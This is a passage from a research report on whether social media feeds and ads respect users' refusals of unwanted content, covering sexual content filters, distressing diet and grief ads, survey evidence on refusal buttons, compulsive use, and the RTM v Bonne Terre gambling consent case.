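The makers of the most explicit videos had hidden them inside innocent footage to get past moderation, and a filter cannot remove explicit material that TikTok has not recognised.

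These results fit with the 2024 tests, in which TikTok kept sexual videos out of teenagers' feeds. The filter may work better in the feed than in the search bar. It also has gaps beyond sexual content. In June 2026, the campaign group People vs Big Tech (2026) reported that four new accounts with Restricted Mode on had received posts promoting self-harm and eating disorders.

Of these tests on Instagram, only Fairplay's used a refusal button. Béjar ran the first round in March 2025 with test Teen Accounts, and researchers from Northeastern and New York University checked the results with him in June and July, according to Fairplay. Instagram recommended sexual content to these accounts even on the strictest setting. All eight announced features for sensitive content had serious flaws or no longer existed. Pressing "not interested" did not significantly change the type of content Instagram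 recommended.

That last result is only weak evidence that the button doesn't work, because the test had no baseline. In tests with a baseline, the button clearly worked on TikTok and YouTube.

Other testers found similar gaps in the default filter. In May 2025, two youth and technology campaign groups reported that Instagram had recommended sexual content to every one of their test Teen Accounts (Fairplay). Saheb Gulati, a high-school student, ran an account for an imaginary 16-year-old boy and in two weeks counted at least 28 Reels describing sexual acts, or about two a day (The Washington Post, 2025). That count means little without knowing how many videos the account saw.

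Meta says that hundreds of millions of teenagers are seeing less sensitive content in Teen Accounts. Both sides could be right, because a filter can remove most sexual videos and still let through two a day. Meta could settle the question by publishing exposure figures for similar teenagers with and without the stricter setting. It already withholds new safety changes from some users for comparison. In the 2021 survey, people who had the changes reported less exposure to disturbing violence than those who did not, but Meta lists no such improvement for unwanted nudity. It may not have made that comparison, since it asked both groups only about problems that a team was working on.

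None of these testers measured how much sexual content an adult account received after they had used it to refuse such content. The 2023 testers used adults' accounts but did not refuse anything. The tests of "Not interested" on TikTok and YouTube covered other topics, but their results suggest that adults who pressed it on every suggestive video would soon see far fewer, though such videos might return if they watched some again.

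Researchers could check this by copying an adult account that had watched suggestive clips, as Kaplan and colleagues did for other topics. They would press the button on some copies, switch others to the strictest filter, and only skip clips on the rest. It would help to run them all for several weeks and count search suggestions as well as videos.

There is some reason to expect platforms to honor a refusal of sexual content more fully than a refusal of a topic such as illness. Instagram and TikTok already run software that looks for sexual content to enforce their own rules, so they could filter it out for adults who refuse it, instead of treating the refusal only as a signal. A strict filter will also hide some art, sex education and videos about breastfeeding, a drawback TikTok accepted for teenagers. An adult who has chosen a strict filter may accept this too, but one who has only pressed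 "Not interested" on a single clip may not.

### Sexual ads

Meta bans pornography in ads as well as posts, but AI Forensics' *Pay-to-Play* (2025) found more than 3,000 pornographic ads that Meta had approved and distributed within a year. Most promoted sexual enhancement products or dating sites. The ads were shown more than 8.2 million times, mainly to middle-aged and older men.

AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates platforms' algorithms, also compared how Meta treated the same images as ads and as ordinary posts. Meta removed the posts but allowed the ads. Its software could therefore recognise the material, and Meta must have applied it less strictly to ads, or not at all. Meta replied that it prohibits such content.

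Later audits have found the same weakness with "nudifiers", apps that turn an ordinary photo into a fake nude. Meta ran more than 25,000 ads for them in 2025, according to Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception. Another audit in 2026 found at least 11,000 more, of which 5,909 promoted websites or came from publishers that Indicator had already reported to Meta. Blocking a known website or publisher doesn't require judging what an image contains, so these ads are harder to excuse than a new ad that slips past review. A Meta executive, Cindy Southworth, said the company does not allow such apps and takes "aggressive steps" against them, according to Riverfront Times' *Meta Ran Ads for AI Nudification Apps*.

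The Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises* reports that Meta approved hundreds of ads containing child sexual abuse material. Meta did not answer the group's questions about how this happened or how many people the ads reached.

Meta earned about $3 billion, nearly a fifth of its 2024 advertising revenue from China, from ads it bans, including those for scams, illegal gambling and pornography, according to internal documents obtained by Reuters (Fortune, 2025). The total is not broken down, so pornography's share could be small.

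It is harder to establish who receives these ads. In the 2023 tests, ads for adult livestreams and sexual chatbots appeared regularly on accounts whose feeds had filled with sexual videos. This suggested to the reporters that Meta was targeting some ads at people it thought were interested in sex. The older men in AI Forensics' data may have been shown the ads for the same reason, or the advertisers may have asked for men of that age.

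If ad delivery works this way, a person who lingers on suggestive clips could get sexual ads too, and the controls would offer little help. Google lets users limit sensitive ads in five categories, which include dating but not sexual content in general. Meta users depend on a ban that the company enforces unevenly. They can hide an ad after seeing it, but neither AI Forensics nor Indicator tested whether hiding one reduces the number they see later.

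### What pornography sites learn about visitors

In *Tracking Sex*, Maris, Libert and Henrichsen (2019) scanned 22,484 pornography sites and found that 93% sent data about visitors to at least one other company. About 45% of the sites' addresses revealed or suggested a particular gender, sexual identity or interest, so a company that learned only which site someone had visited could learn something about that person's sexuality. The researchers could extract a privacy policy from only 17% of the sites.

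The scan shows that data went from the sites to other companies, which gave those companies the opportunity to profile visitors on a very large scale. It does not show how often they did so, because a tracker that counts visits can look the same from outside as one that builds an advertising profile.

The #StopDataPorn campaign accuses Pornhub of profiling users' sexual preferences without valid consent. The alleged harm differs from that of an unwanted video in a feed, because people who visit Pornhub want to see pornography but may not want a lasting record of which kinds they prefer. If the site never asked for consent, users had no chance to refuse, so it did not override a refusal. European law treats data about a person's sex life as sensitive and restricts its use in ad targeting.

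### People who are trying to stop

Someone trying to give up pornography has a history that conflicts with what they now want. On Instagram or TikTok, the feed will seldom show them pornography, because both services ban it. It can still show suggestive clips and promotions for people who sell sexual content elsewhere, as it did to the test accounts in 2024. A ban on explicit images is not enough for this person, because a permitted clip may lead them to the site they are avoiding.

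They would also have trouble sending a consistent signal, like someone who is trying to quit betting but watches a few betting clips on a bad evening. In the TikTok experiment, betting videos seldom returned in large numbers when accounts resumed watching them, perhaps because such videos are rare on TikTok. Suggestive clips may be more common, so a lapse might bring them back more easily.

The accounts in that experiment did not belong to real users, so such tests cannot show whether a recommendation ever caused a person to return to pornography. Finding more sexual videos in the feeds of people who relapse would not show this either. They may have begun watching such videos because they were already relapsing, which would have led the system to recommend more. To test whether recommendations contribute to relapse, researchers could randomly assign people who want to stop watching pornography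 to use either a strict filter or their usual settings, and record both what they see and whether they return to pornography.

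## What people report when they try to refuse

Many people who want to refuse content don't know which controls exist, and those who use them often feel that nothing has changed. In interviews and surveys, people who have had eating disorders or lost relatives describe repeatedly seeing ads about the subject they most want to avoid. These accounts are good evidence of distress and of what people expect the controls to do, but much weaker evidence of whether the controls worked, because people don't notice the videos and ads that did not appear.

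### Which buttons people know

Alongside their tests with simulated accounts, Liu and colleagues surveyed 300 American adults who had used YouTube, and kept the 274 who passed three attention checks. They showed screenshots of each button so people did not need to know its name. They weighted the answers by age and gender to match adult YouTube users in the United States. People who knew a button and had received unwanted recommendations said whether they had used the button in response. Those who had used it rated it from 1 (not at all effective) to 5 (completely effective).

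| Button | Knew of it | Had used it against unwanted videos | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dislike | 94% | 38% | 2.5 |
| "Not interested" | 56% | 83% | 3.4 |
| Delete from watch history | 51% | 54% | 3.8 |
| "Don't recommend channel" | 35% | 81% | 4.1 |

So 44% did not know that "Not interested" existed, with a margin of error of about seven percentage points. Multiplying the first two columns suggests that fewer than half of the people who get unwanted recommendations have ever pressed it. Real awareness may be lower, because the participants came from Prolific, which pays people to take part in studies, and they probably spend more time online than most people.

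The less well known a button was, the higher its users rated it. People who look for an obscure control may be more determined and press it more often. The dislike button, the only one nearly everyone knows, may also be a poor way to refuse, as it was in the tests with simulated accounts.

Some people who know about the "Not interested" button hesitate to use it because they fear it will remove too much. Liu, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Filtering Discomforting Recommendations with Large Language Models*, interviewed 15 people about such buttons on several platforms. Thirteen found the options too vague to express their reason, which could lead the service to remove things they liked. Eleven worried that content they wanted to hide for a while would disappear for good. One watched horror by day but hated getting it at night, and could not express that preference with a single press.

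On Facebook, at least, "Show less" lowers the ranking of similar posts only temporarily, so the fear of permanent removal is mostly misplaced. But people can't know this from looking at the button. Twelve of the 15 also complained that they could not tell whether a service had acted on their feedback.

### Working around the controls

Mozilla asked everyone who installed the browser extension for its YouTube trial to describe a time they had tried to control their recommendations. It received 2,757 responses between December 2021 and April 2022 and interviewed five respondents, according to Mozilla's *‘Nothing changed’*. About 2,160 respondents mentioned using YouTube's own controls. Of these, 39.3% felt that the controls had changed nothing, 27.6% felt that their recommendations had changed, and 23.0% described mixed results.

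Mozilla's summary page, *Does this button work?*, reports that people feel the controls do not change their recommendations "at all". That was the most common answer, but about half of the respondents had noticed at least some change. The respondents had volunteered for a project about unwanted recommendations, so they probably included few satisfied users.

Among those with mixed results, 24% said that unwanted videos disappeared but later returned. Another 12% said that "Don't recommend channel" removed the channel but that similar videos appeared from other channels, as also happened to the simulated accounts. About 9% said that the controls worked only with constant effort. Mozilla attributes both of its quotations about constant effort to one respondent, who is also credited with three other quotations in the same chapter, so the quotations are a poor guide to how common each experience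 was.

One person who kept refusing music theory videos reported that the videos had fallen from half of the homepage to about a sixth. But the person was still refusing them, and Mozilla presents the case as ambivalent.

Many respondents had given up on the buttons or added tactics of their own. The most common tactic was avoiding or ignoring certain videos (224 mentions), followed by using the search bar to show YouTube what they wanted (184). Seventy-three mentioned opening a separate account for certain videos, and 43 used private browsing. Six avoided even hovering over an unwanted video, and five had stopped using YouTube.

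People avoided some videos they wanted to see. One respondent skipped a video for fear that watching it would bring politically extreme recommendations, and an interviewee logged out to watch Super Bowl commercials. They had learned that YouTube recommends more of what they watch, and they did not trust that refusing those recommendations would undo the effect.

Their caution also makes behaviour harder to interpret. When someone skips an interesting video to protect their feed, the system records disinterest. Ghori, Dehpanah and colleagues (2021), in *How does the User's Knowledge of the Recommender Influence their Behavior?*, interviewed 40 users of services such as Amazon, Netflix and YouTube, and found that people changed their behaviour to steer recommendations. The researchers warn that a system may misread such behaviour and recommend less well. If people trusted their refusals to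 work, they could watch what they liked without worrying about the consequences, so their behaviour would also reflect their interests more accurately.

### Ads about dieting, illness and death

Gak, Olojo and Salehi (2022), in *The Distressing Ads That Persist*, interviewed 21 adults with histories of dieting, disordered eating or shame about their bodies. Most were recruited from Reddit groups for Intuitive Eating, an approach that rejects dieting and that some clinicians recommend during recovery. Between December 2020 and March 2021, the researchers showed participants a typical weight-loss ad and six comic strips about ways to respond, such as muting, reporting or commenting on it. Participants then said which they had tried.

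Most participants had muted, blocked or reported such ads, and most thought it had achieved little. One woman said that when she hid an ad, she might not see that exact ad again, but similar ones kept coming. This would be expected if Facebook and other services keep their promise about a single item but do little about the topic. Another participant reported every weight-loss ad as offensive and believed they became less frequent.

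Reporting an ad was an awkward way to refuse it, because platforms asked users to say on the form what was wrong with it. One participant, P11, pointed out that an ad might distress her even if it didn't offend others, and she wanted to be able to say only that she did not want to see it. Platforms use reports to find ads that break their rules, and an ordinary diet ad may not break any.

P11, who was 25 when interviewed, also suspected that advertisers were still using data from when she was 15 and had an eating disorder. Others thought that the systems could not distinguish Intuitive Eating from dieting. After P11 liked a few TikTok videos by fitness instructors who avoid talking about weight, she began to get videos about losing belly fat.

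Participants could only guess at the causes, but their second guess is plausible. A recommender that matches posts by their words or audiences could easily group videos for and against dieting together. Someone who refuses diet content and looks for help with recovery might then give the system new evidence of an interest in diets.

Some participants had acted on the ads. One took up intermittent fasting after filling in a quiz that asked when she had last been at her ideal weight. Another, too young to buy the diet pills she saw in an ad, had an older friend buy them, and they made her ill. Gak and colleagues argue that the ads exploit a vulnerability people already have and that the harm builds up through repetition, but they do not claim that ads cause eating disorders.

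The British eating disorder charity Beat surveyed 182 people with experience of eating disorders, and 64% felt that harmful ads had targeted them personally, according to Beat's *Recovery in a disordered world*. Many respondents thought it too simple to say that ads had caused their illness, but felt that ads helped keep it going or led to relapse, according to Beat's research page. A smaller group saw a more direct link, including one person whose illness "spiraled" after they bought diet pills from a pop-up ad.

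In the Facebook trial, the "See less" setting seemed to cut ads about body weight by about a third, although chance could explain the result. If the estimate is right, someone in recovery who used the setting would still see about two thirds of these ads, and could reasonably feel that it had not helped.

In *The Slow Violence of Surveillance Capitalism*, Wu, Bice and colleagues (2023) asked 1,275 American adults on Prolific whether an ad based on their online activity had recently made them feel violated. About a third (420) said yes, and 315 of them described what had happened. The researchers sorted these accounts into four kinds of harm: distress, loss of autonomy, changes in how people used technology to avoid ads, and harms related to a personal characteristic or vulnerability, such as an illness.

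One participant had briefly looked up headstones for a grandmother and still saw several related ads a day long afterward. Another had briefly researched a heart valve procedure for a friend, and said that most websites now showed ads about it and other heart problems. The second case closely resembles Trattner's example of a person who reads about an illness for a friend.

People made an effort to avoid targeted ads and tracking. One started booking therapy appointments by phone instead of online after seeing ads about depression. A woman who was getting ads for Botox opened a new Instagram account with a false age. Another had set every available privacy option to the maximum and reported that "the tracking persists".

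Ads that appeared soon after a conversation convinced several participants that their phones were listening to them. Journalists and researchers have repeatedly debunked this belief about Facebook. Participants were wrong about the cause of the ads, but their distress was real and led them to take precautions that could not work. One kept their phone in a different room when friends visited, which would do nothing to stop ads based on browsing.

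### Meta's study of teenagers and body image

In the 2023–2024 school year, Meta asked 1,149 teenagers how often they felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram. Its researchers then examined by hand a sample of what these teenagers had seen over three months. They were looking for what they called "eating disorder adjacent" content, which included posts that prominently showed chests, buttocks or thighs, and posts that passed judgement on body types. Reuters' *Instagram shows more ‘eating disorder adjacent’ content to vulnerable teens* (2025) made the study public, and the Deccan Chronicle printed a longer version of the story with these figures:

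| Share of what they saw | 223 teenagers who often felt bad about their bodies | The other teenagers |
|---|---|---|
| Eating disorder adjacent content | 10.5% | 3.3% |
| All provocative content, including risky behaviour, cruelty and suffering | 27% | 13.6% |

Meta's researchers wrote that they could not establish the direction of cause and effect. The posts may have made teenagers feel worse, or teenagers who already felt bad may have searched for such posts or lingered on them, leading Instagram to recommend more. Something else could also have caused both. For example, a teenager who dances competitively might see many posts about bodies and also feel under pressure to be thin.

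Other research supports the second possibility without ruling out the first. In *Impact Ambivalence*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2023) studied how people with eating disorders use online food content, through an exploratory study of 23 people and a more detailed study of 22. Participants sought out the content both because of the disorder and to help themselves recover. They stopped when they noticed it was harming them and returned because they expected it to help. If some of the teenagers behaved this way, feeling bad would lead them to view more, which would make them feel worse, and a single comparison between groups could not separate the two effects.

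Jenny Radesky, a professor of pediatrics who reviewed the study for Reuters, considered its methods robust. She said it supported the idea that Instagram is profiling vulnerable teenagers and feeding them more harmful content, since much of what people see comes from the feed rather than searches. That is plausible, but the published figures do not separate posts that Instagram recommended from posts by accounts the teenagers followed. Meta could test for cause by reducing such posts for a randomly chosen group and later asking everyone the same question about their bodies.

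The study did not test a refusal either, but it found that Meta's existing screening tools, built to find violations of its rules, missed 98.5% of the content that the company thought might be unsuitable for teenagers. Most of that content broke no rule. A filter that relied on those tools would let nearly all of it through, however strict the setting a teenager chose. Meta had recently begun building software to recognise such posts, and said in October 2025 that it had halved the age-restricted content shown to teenagers since July.

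### What people choose when someone asks them

Surveys can also show whether people engage with things they say they do not want. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) tested this with Americans aged 18 to 24. Participants had one minute to scroll through eight real Facebook posts and react as they normally would. They then saw eight different posts of the same types and divided ten coins among them, giving more to the kinds they wanted in an ideal feed.

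Participants gave significantly more coins to reliable sources, but engaged with unreliable ones about as often as with reliable ones. In later interviews, 20 participants ranked 15 posts for an imaginary user, such as a 24-year-old activist. Their rankings resembled a ranking by total engagement less than random orderings did, and put more trustworthy sources at the top.

The researchers wanted to interview people whose actions differed from what they said, so they excluded the four who showed no such gap. The other 34 of the 38 people they could assess had a gap, but the test was lenient. It counted anyone who engaged with a type of unreliable post and later gave that type one coin or none, even though giving one coin is far from a refusal. Someone who divides ten coins as evenly as possible among eight posts gives one coin to six of them, so a person with almost no preference could easily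 qualify.

Participants ranked posts for somebody else, which made them less likely to choose what would make them look good. But people may want a more serious feed for an imaginary activist than for themselves when they are tired.

For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025), Milli and colleagues asked Twitter users about posts from their own feeds. Users did not prefer the political posts in Twitter's ranked feed to those in a chronological feed. The ranking also amplified hostile posts that users said made them feel worse about their political opponents.

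When Milli and colleagues ranked posts by what users said they wanted, angry and hostile posts became rarer, but the new ranking may also have reinforced echo chambers. But in a study by Kim and colleagues, participants' rankings were about as politically mixed as the ranking by engagement, perhaps because the researchers had balanced the posts that participants chose from.

Both studies found differences between what people say they want and what their engagement suggests, though neither involved a refusal button. One of Kim's participants liked a single conspiracy theory post and then received many similar ones, though they hadn't meant the like as a request for more.

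### Why people can misjudge whether a button worked

Someone who has refused a topic is likely to notice every video about it that still appears. If the number falls from 20 a day to five, the button can seem to have failed, because they see the five that remain and not the 15 that were removed. It is much easier to check whether a particular channel has gone. This may be another reason users rated "Don't recommend channel" above "Not interested", although "Not interested" removed more of a topic in the tests with simulated accounts.

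People also don't know what they would have been shown if they hadn't refused. In the Facebook trial, ads about body weight tripled among people who had pressed "See less". Any of them could sincerely have reported that the setting made things worse, but the ads rose even more among people who did not use it.

People can just as easily believe that a refusal worked when it had no effect. In Mozilla's trial, videos similar to the rejected ones became rarer even for people whose button sent nothing to YouTube, so some of them may have been satisfied with a button that did nothing. The participant who thought that reporting weight-loss ads had made them rarer could have been right, or the advertisers' campaigns could have ended.

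Memory errors also affect these reports. Gak and colleagues found that participants at first struggled to recall their experiences with targeted ads because the ads were so common that participants barely noticed them. The sample ad and the comic strips helped, but a distressing example probably brings distressing memories to mind more readily than uneventful ones. Most participants also came from groups that already discussed the harm such ads do, and someone whose ads had stopped after one press of a button would have had little reason to join those discussions.

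People can be wrong even about which settings they have chosen. In *Misalignments and Demographic Differences in Expected and Actual Privacy Settings on Facebook*, Lowens, Scarnecchia and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to compare 195 people's actual settings with what they believed them to be, and found mismatches. Someone who says that Facebook ignored their opt-out may therefore never have opted out. It helps to watch people use the controls. In *Identifying User Needs for Advertising Controls on Facebook*, Habib, Pearman and colleagues (2022) combined a survey with a remote usability study to find out how well the existing ad controls met people's needs.

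None of these errors makes the reports of distress less credible. A person grieving for a grandmother is the best judge of whether three headstone ads a day are bearable, even if there used to be ten. Reports of what people expect also matter, because whether a service has overridden a refusal depends partly on what its users could reasonably expect. Mozilla's respondents were often unsure what each control was meant to do. Liu, Wu and Resnick asked people whether they knew about, used and trusted the buttons, but not what they expected each one to remove.

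## Evidence on compulsive use

Compulsive use is use that continues against a person's considered wish to stop or cut down. People often refuse things in a calm moment but act differently when tired or tempted, and a recommender learns mainly from how they act, so compulsive use makes their refusals less effective. In the most thorough experiment on the subject, self-control problems accounted for an estimated 31% of the time people spent on social media. The experiment did not vary the feed, so it cannot show how much of that time was due to personalisation.

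In the two-self model, the considered self refuses betting clips and the impulsive self watches them a few nights later. If the feed then shows more of them, the person has to refuse again under greater temptation.

### Paying people to cut down, and letting them set limits

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) defines addiction as a combination of habit formation and self-control problems. Habit formation means using something today increases demand for it tomorrow. Self-control problems mean people use more today than they would have chosen in advance. In 2020 the researchers recruited about 2,000 American adults, who installed an app that measured how long they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers on their phones.

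To test for habit formation, the researchers offered a randomly chosen group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. The group reduced its use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. It still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes a day less in the three weeks after that. If habit played no part, use should have returned to normal as soon as the payments stopped.

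To test for self-control problems, researchers gave a randomly chosen group a tool for setting daily limits on each app. A new limit took effect only the next day, so people had to choose it in advance, and most could not lift it immediately once they reached it. Without being paid to use the tool, 78% set limits tight enough to stop them and kept using them into the final weeks. Average use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. People were also willing to give up an average of $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks. Someone with no self-control problems would have little reason to pay for it, since it could only restrict them.

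A time limit resembles a refusal because in both cases a person decides in advance what to avoid later. But the phone enforced the limit no matter how much the person wanted to continue, whereas a feed can count continued use as new evidence of interest.

Participants understood their habits fairly well and correctly predicted that the payments would reduce their use even after the payments ended. People who act on such knowledge would start cutting down before the payments begin, to make the paid weeks easier. The researchers' model predicted an early reduction of 16 minutes a day, but participants cut down by about two. The control group also kept underestimating its future use, by about 4%, although the surveys reminded people of their recent use before asking for predictions. So a person can know that watching betting clips tonight will make the clips harder to resist next week, and still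 watch them.

### Where the 31% comes from

The estimate starts with the effect of the limits in their first three weeks, which was 24.3 minutes a day. Allcott and colleagues assume that the limits eliminated people's self-control problems during that time. They then add the effect of habit, because overusing an app for months also increases a person's demand for it.

The payments provide the size of that effect. For each minute a day that people cut while they were being paid, they used the apps for 0.34 minutes less in the next three weeks (19 ÷ 56) and 0.21 minutes less in the three weeks after that (12 ÷ 56). Some of the 0.21 came from the reduction in the weeks between (0.34 × 0.34 = 0.12). The other 0.10 or so was a direct after-effect of the paid weeks. The model assumes that the direct effect continues to shrink at the same rate, so over time it adds up to

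0.34 + 0.10 + 0.03 + 0.01 + … ≈ 0.49

A steady excess of E minutes a day therefore consists of 24.3 minutes from present temptation and 0.49 × E from the habit that earlier excess created:

E = 24.3 + 0.49 × E

E = 24.3 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 48 minutes

Participants used the six apps for an average of 153 minutes a day before the experiment, and 48 is 31% of 153.

About half of the 31% estimate comes directly from the experiment, and the rest comes from the model. Under the model, the effect of the limits should have grown over the 12 weeks as people's habits weakened, but it shrank slightly. Allcott and colleagues suggest that habits may respond differently to limits than to payments, or that people became less motivated to use the tool. The 16% reduction is better supported, and 31% is a reasonable estimate of the long-run effect if the habit calculation is right.

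The true figure could also be higher. People could get around a limit by using another device, and most of the researchers' alternative assumptions produced larger estimates. But the surveys guided people through setting limits that matched their own ideal use, and the tool would probably have had less effect without that guidance. The participants had also volunteered for a study that involved tracking their phone use. Gentzkow disclosed in the paper that he has done litigation consulting for clients including Facebook.

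People vary widely around the average. In *Digital addiction*, a policy brief on the same experiment, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) estimate that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. When asked about their phone use, 42% said they wanted no change.

People can overuse the apps and still be better off with them than without them. The researchers estimated that self-control problems cost each person $4.62 over three weeks, far less than most estimates of what people gain from social media. The payments slightly improved well-being, mainly because people could concentrate better, but had no significant effect on happiness, anxiety or depression.

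### What overuse adds to a person's record

A recommender learns from all 153 minutes, including the 48 that the average person would have chosen to avoid. Including those 48 minutes does little harm if people watch the same things then as in the rest of their viewing, but it distorts the record of what they want to watch if they overuse some subjects more than others.

Suppose someone intends to spend 105 minutes on a feed but spends 153. Betting clips take up 10% of the intended minutes and half of the extra 48, which comes to about 35 minutes, or 23% of the total. A system that matches the feed to viewing time would show more than twice the share of betting clips that the person would have chosen in advance. If the person presses "Not interested", that signal has to outweigh a viewing record inflated by overuse.

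The experiment recorded how long people used each app but not what they watched, so it cannot show how large this distortion is. Researchers could measure it by asking people to plan a day's viewing in advance and comparing the topics they planned with those they watched.

### What TikTok and Meta found

In October 2024, Kentucky's attorney general sued TikTok and quoted internal documents that were supposed to remain sealed. Faulty redactions let reporters read the hidden passages, which NPR and Kentucky Public Radio published. TikTok's research had linked compulsive use with anxiety and less time for sleep, work and other people. The company had also tested a tool that set a daily time limit for teenagers, and their average use fell from about 108.5 to 107 minutes a day.

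TikTok replied that the complaint used misleading quotations and took outdated documents out of context, and it pointed to safeguards such as default time limits for teenagers. The state's lawyers chose which passages to quote, so they may have left out documents more favorable to TikTok. But the before-and-after figures for the tool are hard to explain by missing context.

TikTok's limit cut use by about 1.4%, compared with 16% in the experiment. The participants differed in age and in how much they wanted to cut down, but the limits also differed. A teenager who reached TikTok's limit could continue by entering a passcode, while most people in the experiment could not immediately override theirs. If this difference explains much of the gap, a control that people can dismiss when tempted does little to help them keep to an earlier decision.

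When Facebook asked users about compulsive use, about one in eight said they had used it compulsively in ways that affected their sleep, work, parenting or relationships, according to documents The Wall Street Journal reported on in November 2021. The company replied that problematic use is not the same as addiction and that it had built tools to help people manage their time. The figure is based on users' own reports, and people may blame an app for lost sleep that has another cause.

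### Whether "addiction" is the right word

Psychologists dispute how many people are addicted to social media, and whether "addiction" is the right term. The DSM-5, the main American manual of mental disorders, lists gambling disorder as a behavioural addiction but does not include social media addiction. The World Health Organization recognises gaming disorder, which relates to video games.

In a 2025 study of 1,204 American adults who used Instagram, Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood argued that people often overestimate their own addiction. Particle News' *USC study finds many adults overstate Instagram addiction* reports that 18% at least partly agreed that they were addicted, but only about 2% had symptoms that suggested a possible addiction, such as cravings, withdrawal and continued use despite serious consequences. News coverage may contribute to the difference. Anderson and Wood found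 4,383 American articles from a three-year period that used the term "social media addiction" and 50 that used "social media habit".

Research reported by Nature Asia (2025) also found that describing frequent use as an addiction can do harm by leading people to blame both themselves and the platform more for that use. If people also come to feel they have less control, they may stop trying to change their settings or habits.

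Estimates of how common addiction is depend heavily on how researchers measure it. *The association between fear of missing out and social media addiction* (2026) cites a prevalence of about 24% among social media users. *A cross-sectional study on social media addiction* classified 18.3% of 720 young students in Madhya Pradesh, India, as addicted because they scored at least 24 on a standard questionnaire. The average score was 19.4, so a threshold of 19 would have included roughly half of the students. In the 2020 experiment, 41% of participants often or always had at least one sign of more severe addiction to their phones. Counting everyone with at least one sign gives a higher estimate than requiring several.

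Anderson and Wood's findings are consistent with those of Allcott and colleagues. Someone who would like to use Instagram for 16% less time has a self-control problem in the economists' sense, but may not have cravings or withdrawal symptoms. The 2% figure is therefore a poor guide to how many people act against their own plans, though a better one to how many might need treatment.

For refusals, the gap between plans and behaviour matters more than a diagnosis of addiction. Someone with a mild habit of watching whatever comes up first can undo their own "Not interested" presses without being addicted. Anderson does not put all the responsibility on users. In Caltech Magazine's *#SoCaltech*, he tells people not to feel bad if they find their use hard to control, because "It's designed that way."

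### A compulsive gambler's case against Sky Betting

In the English case *RTM v Bonne Terre*, the online gambling company Sky Betting and Gaming profiled a customer who gambled compulsively, and used the profile to sell him more gambling while he was struggling to resist it. The customer, whom the courts call RTM to protect his identity, had recovered by early 2019. He sued over the company's use of his data and its marketing during the previous two years, which he said had led him to gamble more and lose more.

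RTM activated his account in April 2017 and clicked "accept and close" on a cookie notice. He said he had opted out of marketing at the time, and for three months the company sent him none. According to the Court of Appeal's *RTM v Bonne Terre Limited & Anor* (2026), the company recorded that he had opted in on 26 July, and it started sending him marketing two days later. RTM did not remember opting in. In April 2018 he ticked boxes to accept new terms and a new privacy notice, and the company recorded that he had chosen to keep his existing marketing preferences. RTM said he would have ticked the boxes only to make the material go away. UK Human Rights Blog's *Gambling with Consent* (2025) reports that he said the company emailed him about twice a day on average.

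The company held around 500 constantly updated data points on each customer, according to Computer Weekly's *High Court*. Decision Marketing's *High Court rules against ‘parasitic’ online ad profiling* explains that these included a customer's favourite time of day for gambling, and that the company used them to build models that predicted what customers would do next. It then improved its marketing based on how customers responded. Its models identified RTM as a "high-value" customer.

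The company also had a safeguard that stopped marketing to customers at high risk of harm, but never applied it to RTM. The financial thresholds were too high for a man of his modest means to reach, even when he was spending all the money he could get. The company's witnesses accepted that some of its most valuable customers might also be among those most at risk. A system that predicts spending will rank a compulsive gambler highly unless another part of the system can detect the compulsion.

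#### The High Court

On 23 January 2025 the High Court ruled for RTM. The law required his consent for marketing emails and for the cookies, and the company also relied on consent to justify profiling him for marketing. Mrs Justice Collins Rice asked whether he had really understood and wanted what he agreed to and, if not, whether he had freely chosen to agree without understanding. She also considered whether the company had enough evidence of his consent.

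The judge found the consent inadequate on every count. RTM had clicked without thinking about it, and his gambling problem had impaired his ability to choose. She thought the 2018 process was good enough to show that most customers who ticked the boxes had made a real choice. But a company that relies on consent must be able to prove it for the particular person who challenges it, and she held that RTM's acts of consent were inseparable from his craving to gamble. She accepted that he had wanted the marketing, and perhaps even craved it, but saw this as part of the problem, because the marketing exploited his compulsion and depended on consent that came from it. She stressed that the ruling was confined to the facts of the case and to industry practices at the time.

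#### The appeal

On 21 April 2026 the Court of Appeal unanimously set this decision aside, holding that the test of consent is objective. A company must show that the person signalled agreement, for example by ticking a box, and that the signal was freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. Judges assess these requirements from the communications between the two sides and the general nature of their relationship. They do not consider what the person was thinking or whether a vulnerability impaired the choice.

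Lord Justice Warby's objections to the High Court's test were practical as well as legal. Under that test, even the best system could not guarantee valid consent, because a company cannot know about every customer's addiction. Companies that sell alcohol would face the same problem, as would companies whose customers are secretly coerced by their partners. He also thought it unclear how impaired a decision would have to be for consent to be invalid, since the law normally holds adults with mental capacity to their unwise choices.

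The company and the data protection regulator had proposed a compromise in which a customer's addiction would affect whether their consent was valid if the company knew or should have known about it. The court rejected this too, because consent depends on what the customer communicated, not on what the company knew. It left open the argument that it is unfair to process a customer's data when the company knew, or should have known, that something had compromised their ability to choose.

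The court also found that RTM had most likely opted in to marketing by ticking a box. It criticised the High Court for deciding the case on an argument that neither side had made. It also said there was no evidence that the company had used cookie data in the marketing RTM complained about. The company had built his profile mainly from his transactions. Some issues, including RTM's claims about fairness, will have to go back to the High Court.

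The Court of Appeal's test stands for now, but on 28 September 2026 the UK Supreme Court gave RTM partial permission to appeal in *Hestview Limited and another (Respondents) v RTM (Appellant)* (2026). One of the issues he raised is whether consent has a subjective element, but the court's case summary does not specify which issues the permission covers.

#### What the case means for refusals

If RTM opted out in April 2017, as he said, one act in July was enough to reverse that decision. Even if he opted out calmly and opted back in during a craving, the later act counts as consent under the Court of Appeal's test as long as it meets the four requirements. The test offers some protection because it requires a clear act directed at the use of data, so merely placing another bet would not amount to consent to marketing. On a feed, by contrast, watching another clip can be enough to bring back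 a refused topic.

No court has yet decided whether the marketing caused RTM to gamble more. The High Court left compensation to be decided later, and a compulsive gambler might have lost as much without any emails. The case is much better evidence of how a company can profile compulsive behaviour than of how much harm this does.

### Separating personalisation from scrolling and notifications

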